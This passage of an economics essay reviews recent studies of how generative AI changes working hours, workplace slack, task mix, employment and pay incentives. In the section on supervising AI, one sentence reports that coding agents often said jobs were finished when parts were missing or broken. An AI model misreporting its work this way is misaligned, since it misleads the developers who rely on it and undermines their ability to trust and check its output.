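Other evidence on developers suggests smaller effects. Agarwal and colleagues tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when engineers used twice as much AI as usual, they saved only about 10 per cent more pieces of code to the company's records. Engineers also used agents for research and planning, which those records don't capture. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that developers submitted 37.2 per cent of AI-assisted code outside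 working hours, compared with 35.8 per cent of other code, and found no consistent difference at weekends.

### Slack at work

Workers in Korea seem to take some of the time AI saves them as leisure at work. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 how long they spent at work, how much of that time they actually worked, and how AI had changed the time each task took. Among people who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 per cent, although about half saw little or no change. Breaks and idle time, which Suh and Oh call on-the-job leisure, rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work.

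Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the time they save mainly as slack, but in their figures slack is only about a third of the saving. In a forty-hour week, the 3.8 per cent saving is about an hour and a half, and the 1.3 points of slack are about half an hour.

They also found almost no correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output. Output may still have risen, because the correlation would also be zero if everyone's output had risen by the same amount. Errors in people's estimates could also hide a real link. People who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output hadn't changed, so they probably value the slack.

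Among Danish workers who used chatbots, by contrast, 85 per cent said they moved some of the time saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to report hours at work and hours of actual work separately than to admit to using AI to take more breaks.

### A different mix of tasks

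Some of the time saved goes into work that AI creates. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of Danish users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8 per cent where employers did not. Around a third of the new AI-related work was checking what AI produced or dealing with ethics and rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, largely because their students were using chatbots.

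Supervising AI can be tiring even when the AI saves work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, and 72 per cent said coding had become more enjoyable. Yet half of the 203 both reported a lower workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. Many often dealt with agents that reported a job as finished when parts were missing or broken.

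Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, describe how such changes can fill the day. Ye observed a 200-person American technology company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. As Ye told Counts in an interview for the University of California, employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They also sent prompts during lunch or in the evening and kept several AI-assisted jobs running at once. They often found this exciting in the moment but felt busier and more stretched overall.

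The study covers one company, with no comparison group and no measure of how hours changed, so it can't show how common this is. But it fits the argument that more enjoyable work can lengthen hours when pay stays the same.

### Lost jobs

AI could also reduce total hours by putting some people out of work while everyone else's week stays the same. The overall figures show little sign of this. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and the loss it reports is tiny compared with the country's total of close to 160 million payroll jobs. Allwork.Space's *AI Has Not Yet Hurt Overall U.S. Employment Or Wages* (2026) reports that European Central Bank researchers found only small effects on total American employment and pay.

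European firms that use AI aren't cutting more jobs than others either. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined a survey of about 5,000 firms. According to The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB*, they found no significant difference in job creation and destruction between firms that do and don't use AI, and frequent users were 4 per cent more likely to hire. But growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, so the hiring result doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

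Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses tend to appear before job creation. A firm that needs fewer support staff can dismiss them within weeks, while a new firm that AI makes possible may spend years developing a product before it hires anyone. Payroll figures also leave out the hours the new firm's founders work.

They find some support for this in the spread of computers. By 1982, established American firms had lost more ground in industries more exposed to automation, and new firms had made up little of the difference. New firms seem to have made up more by 1998, but the later estimates are very imprecise.

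In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only 0.25 per cent and recover in about seven years. American data up to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. Esposito and Zhang say their model predicts this, but they admit that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

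If they are right, a first wave of layoffs would be larger than the lasting loss of work. But hours recover in their model because firms still need people to make and run new products. Near full automation, firms might not need those people, and the early layoffs would look the same whether or not hours later recovered.

### Who keeps the saved hour

The results differ partly because what workers gain from finishing early depends on how their employers pay them. Suppose a translator used to do ten jobs in a forty-hour week, and AI lets her do them in thirty hours. She could stop after ten jobs, or work the full forty hours and do a little over thirteen. The table shows her weekly pay.

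| Type of pay | Ten jobs in 30 hours | Thirteen and a third jobs in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| £20 an hour | £600 | £800 |
| Fixed salary | £800 | £800 |
| £80 a job | £800 | £1,067 |

If she is paid by the hour, she loses £200 by going home early, so she has a reason to stay and either do more or slow down. She gains nothing by doing more on a fixed salary, so she keeps the ten hours unless her employer notices and raises her target. Suh and Oh think many Korean workers have fixed targets, which would explain the slack. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its target, and its developers used the time to produce more.

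If customers pay by the job, the translator's hourly pay rises by a third and she can choose between more money and more free time. But rival translators have the same tools. If competition pushes the price down to £60 a job, she has to work forty hours again to earn £800, and her customers get the whole gain.

Jiang and colleagues found a pattern like this, although their overall estimate looks too high. Hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring and where firms faced strong competition for customers. Monitoring also matters, because a salaried translator can keep her ten free hours only if her employer doesn't know about them. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that AI could help employers monitor.

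Most of the studies also ended too early to capture the effect of capable agents. The American diaries stop in 2023, the Danish records in December 2024 and the Korean survey in June 2025, all before the steep rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. Pay also takes time to adjust, and most of the Danish workers negotiate theirs only once a year.

Even if employers passed on the whole American saving of 2.2 per cent as higher pay, Boppart and Krusell's rule implies that a forty-hour week would shrink by only about ten minutes, which is too little for any of these studies to detect reliably. AI could therefore be affecting hours as earlier technology did without anyone yet being able to tell.

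These studies are useful mainly for the rising-wage case, in which people keep their jobs and live on their wages. They are good evidence that saving time at work doesn't by itself shorten the working week, at least in the first few years and while pay stays the same. But they provide little evidence about the shared-income and unshared-income cases. A Danish accountant who saves an hour a week has no more unearned income than before, so what she does with that hour is a poor guide to how long she would work if she received $1,000 a week in income from machines, or if machines cut her wage to a third of its present level.
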